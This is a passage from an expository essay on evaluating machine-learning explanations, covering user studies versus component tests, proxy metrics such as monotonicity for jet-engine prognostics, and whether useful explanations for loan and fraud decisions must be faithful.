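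If the bank's officers make worse decisions with LIME explanations, the cause may be a wrong linear fit, a confusing chart, or a poor model. Sokol and Vogt therefore propose testing the parts separately, as software engineers do before they test a whole program. Algorithmic tests would show whether the information in an explanation is correct, and user studies would show whether people understand its presentation in a given setting.

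On this view, a new type of explanation or a new way of presenting one needs a user study, but a new way to compute counterfactuals does not, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly as a type of explanation. Transparent models have explanations that are faithful by design, so only the presentation needs testing. This testing is still necessary because, as Sokol and Vogt report, pictures of decision trees have misled people into thinking that the feature at the top must be the most important.

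The proposal would save effort and make failures easier to trace. But it fits poorly with Sokol and Vogt's own warning that results do not transfer between settings. If they are right, a bank cannot use earlier studies of counterfactuals to establish whether its own applicants will understand the ones it gives them. The parts can also interact. For example, a chart that works for three attributions may fail for a method that returns thirty. Testing the parts first is a good way to decide which systems to test in a full experiment, but the bank still needs that experiment before it claims that its explanations improve decisions.

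### Measuring usefulness without people

Evaluators have also looked for signs of usefulness without recruiting participants. In prediction appraisal, for example, they check whether explanations of correct predictions differ from explanations of wrong ones. They can do this by training a second model to tell the two apart and measuring its accuracy on new cases.

A second model could add up the Shapley values to recover the original model's score, then do well at predicting errors just by flagging every case with a score near 0, where the original model is least confident. The evaluator should therefore check whether the explanations improve on a baseline that uses the score alone. Even if they do, loan officers may not notice the pattern that the second model found.

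A test of the degree of explainability checks whether a notice answers standard questions, such as why the model gave its output and what would change that output. The test can reveal that the notice leaves out something applicants want to know, but a notice with invented reasons can answer as many questions as an accurate one.

Some fields have measures of their own. Engineers who predict how long a jet engine will last look for signals that move steadily in one direction as the engine wears, follow a similar course in different engines, and reach similar values when engines fail. An evaluator can apply the same standards to a feature's attributions over an engine's life. For the first standard, a common formula for n successive values is

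monotonicity = | number of rises − number of falls | / (n − 1)

If an attribution rises 8 times and falls twice over 11 flights, its monotonicity is 0.6. A high value makes the explanation easier to use for planning maintenance, provided the wear cannot reverse. If mechanics clean or repair the engine halfway through, a correct attribution should fall, which would lower its score. An explanation that only reported the number of flights would score 1 whatever the model had learned.

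Other approaches simulate the user. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes four stages of evaluation, from cheap general tests to expensive studies of a specific task. In one stage, researchers use only an algorithm to evaluate explanations for a particular purpose. Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can stand in for human participants, because settings differ so much.

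*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses calculation more modestly, to estimate the largest benefit an explanation could bring. It compares the best performance possible using only people's unaided decisions with the best possible using those decisions and the explanation. If the two are almost equal, the explanation contains little that people do not already know, so even an ideal user could gain little from it.

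The paper applies this to two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They did little for judgements of whether a text was positive or negative, where they added almost no information to what people could see for themselves. The paper therefore suggests a pilot in which people work without explanations, so that the evaluator can then choose explanations that supply the information those people lack. This is cheaper than a full experiment and can rule out explanations that have no real chance of helping, but a large potential benefit does not mean that real users will achieve it.

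### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

An experiment can show that explanations improve decisions without showing that the explanations are true. Pinto and Paquette note that tests on the real task measure how well people understand an explanation but do not directly assess its faithfulness. People can understand an unfaithful explanation or fail to understand a faithful one.

Unfaithful explanations can make people trust a model they should reject. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when given misleading explanations as when given truthful ones that revealed the bias. Sokol and Vogt call effective but incorrect explanations dangerous, and correct but ineffective ones a wasted effort.

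A faithful explanation may have no effect because the user already knows the information in it, ignores it, or would make the same decision anyway. If a loan officer already agrees with a denial, even a perfect account of the formula will not change the outcome. The fraud experiments may include cases like this, but neither reports how faithful the explanations were to the retailer's model, so it is unclear whether the explanations failed because they were wrong or because even accurate ones would not have helped.

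Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be at least minimally faithful and understandable, though they accept that it need not always be perfectly faithful. Others hold that an approximate explanation is acceptable if it gives particular users enough understanding for a particular task. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground railway map, which distorts distances and directions but still helps passengers reach the right station.

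The transit map supports simplifying an explanation more strongly than it supports making one unfaithful, because it accurately shows the order of the stations and where the lines meet. Passengers rely on those facts, not on the distances. Similarly, a notice explaining a decision to an applicant can leave out the size of each effect and still be faithful. But it cannot name a factor that the model ignored, because US law requires the real reasons and applicants may spend months improving something that makes no difference.

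The case for not requiring faithfulness is stronger when the user cares about the decision rather than the model. Suppose a fraud analyst reads in an explanation that the billing and shipping addresses differ, although the model never compared them. The mismatch is real evidence of fraud that the analyst may have missed, so the explanation could improve the decision.

However, the analyst may assume the score already takes the mismatch into account. A moderate score would then seem reassuring, and the analyst might approve a payment the mismatch should have led them to decline. Presenting the mismatch as a separate warning, instead of a reason for the score, would give the analyst the same information without encouraging this false assumption.
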